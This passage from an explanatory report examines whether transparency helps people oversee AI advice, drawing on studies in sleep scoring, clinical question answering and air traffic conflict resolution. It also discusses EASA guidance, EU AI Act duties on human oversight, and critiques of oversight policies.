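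Kraft and colleagues also caution that a high ratio shows closeness to the AI's training standard and may reflect compliance. They therefore built a second standard by combining the clinical annotations with those that scorers had made without help. By this standard, quality control with the AI, averaged over both kinds of assistance, did not improve the average F1, which was 0.57 before and after. Recall rose from 0.69 to 0.84, but precision fell from 0.51 to 0.44. Scorers had added many of the AI's suggestions, especially with transparent assistance, and deleted very few of their own marks. The researchers conclude that scorers generally could not tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The second standard is also limited, because the scorers' unaided annotations agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

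The study is weak evidence that transparency helps people catch a machine's errors. A sleep clinic that wants its staff to score alike could still find the system useful, because the scorers' results varied less with the AI than without it.

The scorers rated their trust in the transparent version at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the opaque version and 8.4 for their confidence in their own manual scoring. All eight said they fully understood the explanations. Yet breathing movements and pulse had the most influence on the model, whereas the guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain's activity. One scorer asked for the model to give more weight to brain activity. Another, who said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, accepted most of its suggestions in quality control and had the lowest precision of the group.

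Transparency also lengthened the median session, from 38 to 66 minutes in quality control and from 18 to 36 minutes when scorers had the AI's help from the start, partly because the protocol required them to engage with the explanations. Six of the eight scorers preferred having the AI from the start, although quality control gave more accurate counts.

In quality control, scorers do their own scoring before they see the AI's suggestions. In the apartment experiments, answering first seemed to protect people from a bad prediction. It protected the sleep scorers less, probably because a scorer who misses an arousal has made no mark to defend. When the AI flagged a stretch the scorer had left blank, the scorer could easily believe they had overlooked something.

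### One patient or thousands

The pneumonia experts looked at a model's behaviour across all its patients, while Jabbour's clinicians saw three biased predictions each. A bias is a pattern across patients, so it is much easier to find by looking at many patients' results together. Suppose a hospital tests the biased pneumonia model on 200 past patients aged 80 or over, 60 of whom had pneumonia. The model would diagnose pneumonia in all 200 and be wrong 140 times, so staff could see the problem without a heatmap.

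Jabbour recommends this kind of validation before a hospital uses a model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations of opaque models. They want experts to verify predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

However, checking the model against outcomes would not have caught the asthma problem. Asthma patients in the records did survive more often, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored well on past patients. Finding the flaw took a readable curve and a doctor who knew that asthma is dangerous. This case is the best medical argument for the model-centred account, though, as with the apartment model, people found the flaw by examining the model before use.

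### Evidence that a clinician can check

For a clinician with one patient, the most useful explanation would point to something they can verify. A sleep scorer can check whether the brain signal changes at the marked moment. One scorer reported that the AI had picked up leg movements the scorer had missed. This information about the patient is useful whether or not it faithfully describes how the model works.

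Saliency maps can work in this way too. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which experts with saliency maps were more likely to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The paper accepts that the maps cannot reliably reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation, but argues that they may still help people judge individual outputs. That would be consistent with Jabbour's results if a map helps mainly by pointing the reader to a visible finding, such as a shadow on the lung, and fails when the reader has to work out what is wrong with the model.

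*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) supports this idea, at least for where people look. The study concerned fluid around the lungs, which is often visible on a chest X-ray. The AI's advice was right for 18 images and wrong for six, always the same six, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of those images.

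An explanation that people could check may also persuade them when they don't check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then compared advice with a supporting citation to advice without one.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
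| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician was wrong at first and adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right at first and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

These figures come from sorting the answers by whether they had support, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the gap. But the pattern is what one would expect if physicians treated a citation as a sign of quality. Physicians can use a source to catch a wrong answer only if they read it closely enough to see that it doesn't settle the case, and busy physicians have little time for that.

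## Air traffic control: three kinds of transparency for one task

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft that are due to come closer than this are in conflict, and a controller has to change the heading, speed or altitude of at least one of them. Researchers are developing programs that propose a solution, or carry it out unless the controller objects.

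A controller can check such a proposal more easily than a clinician can check an AI's reading of an X-ray, because geometry determines whether two aircraft will pass safely and both aircraft are on the radar screen. Designers have also tried all three kinds of transparency on this task. Some have shown controllers the limits that the traffic imposes, some have shown how the algorithm searched for its answer, and some have tried to fit the information or the advice to the controller. They worked separately and measured different things, so their results can be compared only roughly.

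### A conflict between two aircraft

Suppose aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north at the same altitude, both at 480 knots. B is 20 nautical miles east and 24 miles south of A. Write r for B's position relative to A, and v for B's velocity relative to A. If neither aircraft turns, they are closest after a time

t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

and the distance between them is then

d = |r + v × t|

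With east and north as positive, r is (20, −24). B's velocity is (0, 480) and A's is (480, 0), so v is (−480, 480). This gives r · v = −9,600 − 11,520 = −21,120 and |v|² = 460,800, so t is 0.0458 hours, or 2 minutes 45 seconds. Each aircraft flies 22 miles in that time. B is then 2 miles west and 2 miles south of A, so they are √8, or about 2.8, miles apart, which is a conflict.

Suppose a program advises the controller to turn A 20 degrees to the right. The two aircraft would then pass at 2.6 miles, slightly closer than if nobody had done anything, because the turn points A towards the side B is coming from. With a left turn of 20 degrees, they would pass at 8.2 miles. The advice still looks sensible, because A would otherwise cross just in front of B and the right turn takes it behind.

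### The solution space diagram

Few people could work this out in their heads with a dozen aircraft on the screen. The solution space diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed, shows the answer for every speed and heading at once. It applies ecological interface design, the method behind the process-plant displays. To build the diagram for aircraft A, the software takes four steps:

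1. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch the circle. If A's motion relative to B points between these lines, A will enter the circle.
2. It shifts the resulting wedge by B's velocity. The wedge now covers A's actual speeds and headings, which are what a controller can change.
3. It keeps only the part of the wedge between A's lowest and highest possible speeds, which form a ring around A.
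4. It repeats this for every other aircraft nearby.

The controller sees a ring with one triangular zone for each aircraft that could get in the way, and an arrow showing A's current speed and heading. If the tip of the arrow lies inside a triangle, A is in conflict. The controller can drag the tip to a clear part of the ring and send the new speed and heading to A.

In the example, A and B are 31.2 miles apart, so each edge of the wedge makes an angle of sin⁻¹(5 ÷ 31.2), or 9.2 degrees, with the line from A to B. The direction of A's motion relative to B has to be more than 9.2 degrees away from that line for the two to pass safely.

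| Instruction to A | Angle from the line to B | Closest approach | Tip of the arrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2° on one side | 2.8 miles | Inside the triangle |
| Turn 20° right | 4.8° on the other side | 2.6 miles | Inside the triangle |
| Turn 20° left | 15.2° | 8.2 miles | Clear |

The right turn moves the tip of the arrow across the middle of the triangle but not out the other side. By comparing the advice with the diagram, a controller can see that the advice fails and which turns would work. At 480 knots, the triangle covers every heading from 8 degrees left of A's present course to 29 degrees right of it. A left turn of 10 degrees would be enough, but a right turn would have to be larger than 29 degrees.

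The controller needs no information about the program to reject its advice. But the diagram doesn't explain the mistake, so the controller can't tell whether the program is likely to repeat it. The diagram also doesn't show which of the safe options is best, so the controller still has to weigh the extra distance, the destination and the margin for error.

### Advice based on a wrong position

A diagram like this depends on the quality of its data. Radar supplies an aircraft's position, ground speed and altitude, but not its destination or the range of speeds it can fly. Aircraft can broadcast the missing information, along with their own estimate of their position, through a system called ADS-B. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 miles in the broadcast positions, according to *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and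 colleagues, 2017).

Suppose B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its true one. A program that relies on the broadcast places B 31.5 miles south of A's track instead of 24, and calculates that the two will pass 8.1 miles apart. It reports no conflict, although they will still pass 2.8 miles apart. A solution space diagram drawn from the same broadcast would also show A's arrow outside B's triangle. The only clue would be the triangle's direction. A triangle points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, but this one would point about 7 degrees away from where the radar shows B. A controller could spot this with two aircraft on the screen, but with more aircraft, overlapping triangles would soon hide it.

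Borst and colleagues tested whether it helps to link the diagram explicitly to the radar picture. Sixteen students and staff at Delft took part. All knew the diagram from earlier experiments or courses, but none was a professional controller. Eight could click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft it represented, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The other eight had the same diagram without these links. No group used an ordinary radar screen, so the experiment could not show what the diagram itself adds.

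Each participant supervised four short runs at three times normal speed, with about 11 aircraft in view. Two runs had orderly traffic and two had complex traffic. In one run of each kind, one aircraft broadcast a position that lagged 7.5 miles behind its true position. A program gave four pieces of advice per run. Three of the four were wrong in each run with the fault, so six of the sixteen were wrong overall. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, after which the program would carry it out. They knew that position errors could occur, but not how many aircraft would have one or exactly what the error would be.

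The participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if someone identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its position lagged. People with the links did this significantly more often in complex traffic (p = 0.046), but not in orderly traffic. The evidence is modest because the researchers tested many outcomes on two groups of eight, and this result only just passed the usual threshold.

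People with the links also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not significant, and both groups accepted a good deal of it. One participant in each group accepted all six wrong pieces. Borst and colleagues attribute part of this acceptance to how the simulator worked. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the program had given advice about it, so ten of the sixteen used the accept and reject buttons mainly to get control, accepting the advice and then changing the aircraft's course themselves. The accept button was also above the reject button, which may have made it the easier choice.

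The correct rejection rate, used to measure oversight, counts every accepted error as a failure of supervision. But some participants in this experiment may have accepted an error they understood, intending to repair it a moment later. Others misread the fault, believing that the faulty aircraft was off to one side of its reported position. They judged the advice to be merely inefficient and adjusted it in ways that left the real problem unsolved. Both groups pressed the same button, and only their spoken comments could distinguish them.

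The researchers had hoped that the links would reduce the number of diagrams people needed to inspect, but in orderly traffic with a fault, people with the links inspected more diagrams and took longer to respond. Participants in both groups also steered more than they had to, giving 349 commands in total when 256 would have been enough. Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in displaying every workable solution, because it gives people more reasons to disagree with the one the program proposes. This is a drawback for an airline that wants efficient routes, but mostly a benefit for oversight, as long as the controller's own solution is safe.

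### Three European prototypes

SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, funded several projects on transparent AI. Three of them dealt with conflicts between aircraft and produced quite different displays.

ARTIMATION came closest to the model-centred account. Its program was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and selection. Each candidate is a set of routes. The algorithm scores it by how long any conflicts last, how long the routes are, and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, compared three ways to present the result:

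- The plain solution, which the project called the "black box", showed the new routes, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added what the algorithm had explored, with green areas for good routes and red areas for routes that led to conflicts. A controller could see from it how long a turn could wait.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step. It could add a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller did not act straight away.

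Nine experts with more than ten years in air traffic work tried all three in a simulation and rated how much they agreed with various statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| I understand why the program proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
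| I understand why the program proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| The tool improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

Eight of the nine preferred the plain solution, mainly because they could decide faster with it. One said that controllers have a single second to understand what a tool proposes. They found the heat map confusing, partly because controllers associate red with situations that need immediate action.

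Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations increase trust and situation awareness, but the ratings are too weak to support this. With nine people, an average gap of 0.33 is three points in total, which would disappear if three people had each chosen one step lower on the scale. The second and third rows of the table are more informative. The heat map and storyboard were supposed to explain why the algorithm had chosen its solution, but the controllers felt they understood this no better than with the plain display.

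The plain display was also less opaque than its name implies. It showed how far apart the aircraft were predicted to pass, which was 2.6 miles for the bad right turn. The controllers turned down the explanation of the algorithm's search but still had the information that matters most for judging the result.

Zou and Borst's review of the field describes the displays and a few findings from the other two projects. The first version of MAHALO's display showed the proposed heading and speed as a line. A second version added the solution space diagram, and a third also included text stating the closest approach the program was aiming for and its purpose. The project also tried to match the advice to each controller's own way of solving conflicts. Zou and Borst report that controllers accepted advice in their own style more readily than transparent advice, and that more personal advice might reduce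 the need for transparency.

That conclusion holds for acceptance, but not for catching errors. Controllers who habitually send one aircraft behind the other would see the advice to turn A right by 20 degrees as something they might have done themselves, and would probably be less inclined to check it. Personalising the advice adds no evidence about whether it is right, and removes the surprise that might have prompted a second look. This is consistent with ARTIMATION, where controllers said that a solution different from their own forced them to think twice, or even made them doubt their own.

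TAPAS used tables showing the geometry of the closest approach, the suggested actions and the expected outcomes. The project's user study suggested that such information, which maintains a controller's situation awareness, may be enough to build trust in AI. This follows the user-centred account and resembles the levels of agent transparency developed for uncrewed vehicles.

For the bad right turn, a table of outcomes would probably be the fastest display to read, because a controller could see "2.6 miles" without interpreting a diagram. But if the program had B's position wrong by 7.5 miles, the same table would show a comfortable 8.1 miles. Its figures would all agree, because the program calculated them from the same wrong position. A heat map of the algorithm's search would repeat the error too. With the diagram, the controller can at least compare B's position against an independent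 source, the radar picture.

The findings from all three projects concern what controllers preferred, trusted or accepted. ARTIMATION did not measure whether controllers caught wrong advice, and neither acceptance nor trust shows whether they did.

### Seven kinds of information about a route

Zou and Borst wanted a scheme that would cover all of these displays. They developed it for drones, which will have to share the airspace around airports with crewed aircraft. They assume that there will be too many drones for people to steer by hand, so a central program will plan the routes and a person will supervise the program.

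Their taxonomy sorts what such a program could disclose into seven categories, which belong to three kinds of transparency.

| Kind | Category | Example for a drone's route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | Solution | The new route, with each planned change of heading or altitude |
| Operational | Purpose | The program is looking for the fastest route without a conflict |
| Operational | Expected outcomes | Where, when and how closely the drone will pass a crewed aircraft |
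| Domain | Domain constraints | The area within reach of the battery, the wind, the required separation |
| Engineering | Explored solutions | The other routes that the program considered |
| Engineering | Cost values | The score it gave to each of them |
| Engineering | Computational process | An animation of the search |

Operational transparency shows a supervisor what the program plans to do and what result to expect. Engineering transparency shows how the program searched, evaluated and computed. Domain transparency shows the constraints on any solution, and Zou and Borst place it between the other two because it helps to explain both. The constraints determine whether the proposed route is feasible and explain why the program searched only part of the map.

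In the example with aircraft A and B, the right turn and its 2.6 miles are operational information, and the triangle in the diagram is domain information. Engineering information would include the other turns the program tried and their scores. It might show that the program had evaluated the left turn and rejected it because of the extra distance, which would help someone repairing the program.

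### What 12 controllers and 12 drone experts asked for

Zou and Borst turned the categories into 20 pieces of information and drew 14 sketches of how to display them. They then sent a questionnaire to 12 licensed air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts, such as engineers and drone pilots, in Europe and China. The respondents rated how useful each item would be to someone supervising the route planner near Rotterdam The Hague Airport.

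The questionnaire described three situations. In the simple situation, a drone with medical supplies had to fly from Rotterdam to Delft, past the end of a runway where a crewed aircraft was about to land. The complex situation involved several drones on different missions. In the failure situation, the program could not find a route for the medical drone. Respondents first rated all 20 items from written descriptions. Later they rated the sketches, but only for the simple and complex situations.

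Both groups rated operational transparency above engineering transparency, and the differences were large and statistically significant. One controller wanted to know why the program proposed a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but saw no use in knowing how the program had found it. A drone expert thought the program's inner workings were something to look at afterwards, and more than a quarter of the controllers would never display them.

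Ratings for engineering transparency rose in the failure case, when respondents wanted to find out what had gone wrong inside the program. This was sensible, because a display of constraints would show that a planner had found no route due to a low battery or strong headwind, but only engineering information would show that its search grid was too coarse to fit a path between two obstacles. The statistical support for the rise is limited. Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher in the failure case than in the complex one, but the drone experts' ratings did not differ significantly between situations at this stage.

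Some evidence suggests that engineering information does help people understand a planner if they have time to study it. Berning's (2021) master's thesis at Delft, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, took an ecological display for rerouting aircraft and added the constraints that guided the algorithm. Ten participants answered questions about the algorithm's decisions, and greater transparency significantly increased both their actual and perceived understanding. Participants who began with the system's goal and worked down to the details did better on questions about the algorithm's strategy, but the opposite order was more useful for predicting its reasons. All the traffic situations were frozen, so participants didn't have to control aircraft while trying to understand the algorithm.

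The two groups in the survey also differed on some of the information they wanted. Drone experts valued the predicted probability that two aircraft would come too close. Controllers put more weight on where this would happen and the smallest distance between the aircraft, and one objected that air traffic control doesn't work with probabilities. Another would increase the separation if it looked too small, whatever the probability.

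Respondents also sorted the 20 items into categories of their own. Zou and Borst had not told them about the three kinds of transparency, but both groups of respondents produced nearly the same three clusters. The researchers take this as support for the taxonomy, though the clusters fit it only partly. One contained the expected outcomes, another combined the solution with most of the constraints, and the third combined the internal process with the program's goals, which the taxonomy counts as operational. People seem to separate how a program works from what it proposes, but they distinguish less sharply between a solution and its constraints.

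Zou and Borst acknowledge that their questionnaire collected only subjective ratings, from a small sample of people who never used the displays with moving traffic. It cannot show how long people would need to read a display, how much work the display would add, or whether they would act in time. Preferences may also change with use, and the nuclear crews at Halden showed that people can like a display that does not help them notice problems.

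In the failure case, the program found no route, so the respondents knew from the start that it had failed and were deciding what they would need to diagnose the failure. This leaves out the harder problem for a supervisor, which is a route that looks fine but is wrong, like the right turn, because the supervisor has no cue to start diagnosing.

The answers about complex traffic raise a similar difficulty. Respondents wanted less information when there were more drones because they feared being overwhelmed. Zou and Borst point out that conflicts are also more likely then, so supervisors may need more support. They recommend training people to find the relevant information quickly and showing it on demand. They plan to test the displays in simulations with live traffic.

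### An assistant that takes over routine tasks

CODA, a newer European project, deals with tasks other than separation itself, such as routine coordination with neighbouring sectors. Its digital assistant offers to take over these tasks when the controller is busy. It estimates workload from the traffic, the number of tasks and possibly physiological signals such as brain activity and heart rate. Controllers keep full responsibility for separation.

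The assistant has three modes. In Manual, it only informs the controller. In Proactive-Light, it recommends a task that it could take over and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it notifies the controller and takes over the task unless the controller vetoes the change. The display has one column for the controller's tasks and one for the assistant's, and a task moves to the other column when its owner changes.

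Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, report three design workshops, which took place between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight experienced controllers took part over the series, along with some students, though only two of the experts attended each of the last two sessions. Much of what they asked for was about time and control:

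- The first version gave them five seconds to veto a takeover. They considered this far too short, and suggested ten or fifteen. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any point before the assistant had started on it.
- They wanted to see changes of mode several minutes ahead, because they plan their traffic about five minutes ahead.
- They wanted a symbol on the radar screen beside anything the assistant had changed.
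- They did not want a running display of their own mental state. A single warning of fatigue would do, with details for anyone who asked.

The controllers complained that they could not see what the assistant was doing, but they did not ask for fuller explanations. The designers therefore limited the explanations to five questions: what has changed, which flight or task it affects, why now, what happens next, and what the controller can do about it. A short notice appears automatically, and the details are available on request. Nearly all of this is what Zou and Borst call operational transparency.

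One participant said, "You don't want to lose time by checking." This is reasonable for routine tasks, since an assistant that needs constant checking saves no work. But a veto becomes a formality if the controller doesn't check. In Proactive-Strong, the assistant proceeds whether the controller has looked and agreed or was too busy to look. A longer veto window helps only if the controller uses it, and the assistant is most likely to step in when the controller has the least time. Veyrié and colleagues present their results as design requirements and did not measure whether the display improves workload, awareness or the detection of mistakes.

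### What the European regulator expects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on rules for AI in aviation for several years, and Zou and Borst drew on its plans when they named operational and engineering transparency. In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It says the amount of explanation should suit the safety risk and the situation. EASA doesn't specify what a display must show, so a plain solution with a predicted distance might be enough in a busy sector, while an engineer certifying the program would need much more.

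EASA's technical guidance makes this division explicit in a document with separate chapters on explainability for development and for use after operations, and on "operational explainability". Someone who investigates an incident has time to study the algorithm's search, which fits the ARTIMATION controllers' view that explanations belong in training and debriefings.

The agency also sorts AI by its relationship with the user. Level 0 systems process information without a link to any decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, as a program does when it only recommends a turn. Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight. Advice that takes effect unless the controller rejects it within 30 seconds, as in the Delft experiment, seems to belong at this level. Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. According to Veyrié and colleagues, EASA's 2024 guidance for Level 2 emphasizes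 operational explainability, users' trust and the division of tasks between person and machine.

On human oversight, EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It expects the human to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its failures. It suggests that authorities ask, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Unlike a survey of preferences, a simulation with wrong advice and faulty position data could answer that question for a conflict-solving program, if it recorded what controllers noticed as well as which button they pressed.

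Most of this is still guidance. According to its roadmap for AI, EASA has applied its first two guidance papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU's AI Act and would at first cover only certain areas of aviation. In June 2026 it released a third version of the guidance for comment. This version extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user may be remote or absent. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

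## European law: transparency as a duty owed to overseers

EASA's rules cover only aviation. For most other sectors, the European Union made human oversight a legal requirement in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, or serve sensitive purposes, such as hiring or lending. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

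### Duties of providers and deployers

Three articles connect transparency with oversight. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

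Under *Article 14*, providers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
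- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The instructions go to the deployer, usually an organisation, so the overseer may see only what the organisation passes on. The requirements for training and support should help. The requirement for authority addresses the problem in the Polish job centres, where some managers stopped advisers from overriding the algorithm. None of the three articles deals directly with incentives like those in Robodebt, where management rewarded staff for speed. Fitting intentions therefore gets the least attention of the conditions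 that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

The Act is also weak on automation bias, since overseers only have to be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. They question whether the law should require awareness or regulate the risk itself. In the vehicle-choice experiment, participants who knew that the advice could be wrong still accepted a lot of bad advice, which supports their doubt about requiring awareness.

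When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

### A recruiter with 400 applications

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job. An AI system scores each one from 0 to 100, then recommends inviting the 100 applicants who score at least 70 and rejecting the other 300. A recruiter has to approve both the invitations and the rejections. The Act classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk. The table shows what the recruiter could see under each article.

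| | Who must act | What the recruiter could have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13 | Provider | Instructions stating which jobs the system is for, how accurate it was in tests, and that it is less accurate for people with career breaks |
| Article 14 | Provider, sometimes with measures for the employer to carry out | A screen that helps the recruiter interpret each score, a warning about automation bias, and buttons to overturn a recommendation or stop the system |
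| Article 26 | Employer | Training, support, and the authority to invite someone the system rejected |

The warning about career breaks is less certain than the table suggests, because providers have to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The three articles also do not specify how much time the recruiter should have for each application or what share of the system's mistakes they should catch. An employer could supply everything in the table and still have a recruiter who approves all 300 rejections without reading them.

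The AI Act's wording fits the user-centred account best. Article 13 requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" and instructions that deployers can understand. Overseers need to know the system's capacities and limitations, which Liao and Wortman Vaughan would call functional understanding. The Act gives less weight to the model-centred account. Providers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account.

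Neither article mentions the constraints of the work domain, though a provider could use them to comply. For example, if the job requires a lorry licence, the screen could show that requirement beside each applicant's qualifications. The recruiter would then notice if the system had recommended someone who cannot legally drive the lorry.

### New dates, draft standards and guidance

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

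Many systems will have longer to comply, because a provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers. A recruiter could therefore spend years using software that never had to comply with Article 13 or 14.

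The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Article 26 separately requires competent overseers.

Much of the practical detail will come from European standards. These are voluntary, but once the Commission has officially cited a standard, authorities presume that a system that meets it complies with the matching parts of the Act. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft on human oversight in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes reaction times, overload, and three types of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact. It also has separate entries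 for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. If the final standard requires such tests, it will be more demanding than the wording of Article 14.

A document that the European Commission released in May, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is meant to help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply will follow separately. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status under the draft. An employer therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having a recruiter sign off on the results. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

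### Explanations for the person affected

European law also gives rights to the people whom automated decisions affect. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but they can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. People can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

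In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

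Article 86 of the AI Act adds a similar right. A person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so the right could cover a job applicant whose rejection a recruiter approved.

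Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, sets a demanding standard for the right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations that enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

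The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems seems to cover this article. The right will probably have little effect before then.

### One contested decision or 300 rejections

An explanation that helps someone contest a decision may be of little use to an overseer. Suppose the recruitment system gave an applicant 66 points, but would have given her 74, enough for an invitation, if she had not had a 14-month gap in her employment. The Court suggested this kind of explanation, and the applicant can use it because she may know that she was on parental leave or that the software misread a date. She has only one decision to examine, has a strong reason to examine it carefully, and knows facts about her life that the recruiter doesn't.

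The recruiter has 300 such explanations. At three minutes each, reading them would take 15 hours, and most would look reasonable on their own. The problem is easier to see in the totals:

| | Applicants | Rejected | Share rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap of more than a year | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| No such gap | 340 | 246 | 72% |

Suppose that 11 of the 54 would have reached 70 points if the system had ignored gaps. It would then have rejected 43 of the 60, or 72%, the same share as for everyone else. A list of those 11 people would be much more useful to the recruiter, who could review their applications in under two hours at ten minutes each. The software could produce the list from the same calculations that explain individual rejections, but someone would have to think of testing for gaps. The recruiter would still have to read the applications to judge whether these people suit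 the job.

Checking a random sample would not replace the list. The EDPS accepts sampling when there are too many decisions to check individually, but warns that it can miss errors outside the sample. A random sample of 30 rejections would on average contain only one of the 11. The EDPS recommends checking more of the high-risk cases and those in which the system has low confidence.

Complaints from applicants would not reveal all the errors either. People contest decisions that go against them, so none of the 100 invited applicants is likely to complain that their score was too high. An overseer has to look for scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. The employer may also have to defend its decisions later, so it has a reason to write explanations that make them look sound, but an overseer needs to know why a decision might be wrong.

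### Oversight without evidence

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green criticized the idea behind such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, if people cannot catch the errors, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

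Green's remedy is institutional oversight in two stages. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it gained approval.

The EDPS, which cites Green, reached a similar diagnosis in September 2025. It listed twelve false assumptions about human oversight:

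- Two concern the technology: that a system will only operate in the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over control when something unusual happens.
- Seven concern how people and machines interact: that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that supervisors have real authority, that people and machines work better together, that supervisors have suitable means to override the system, that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's flaws.
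- Three concern the supervisors themselves: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

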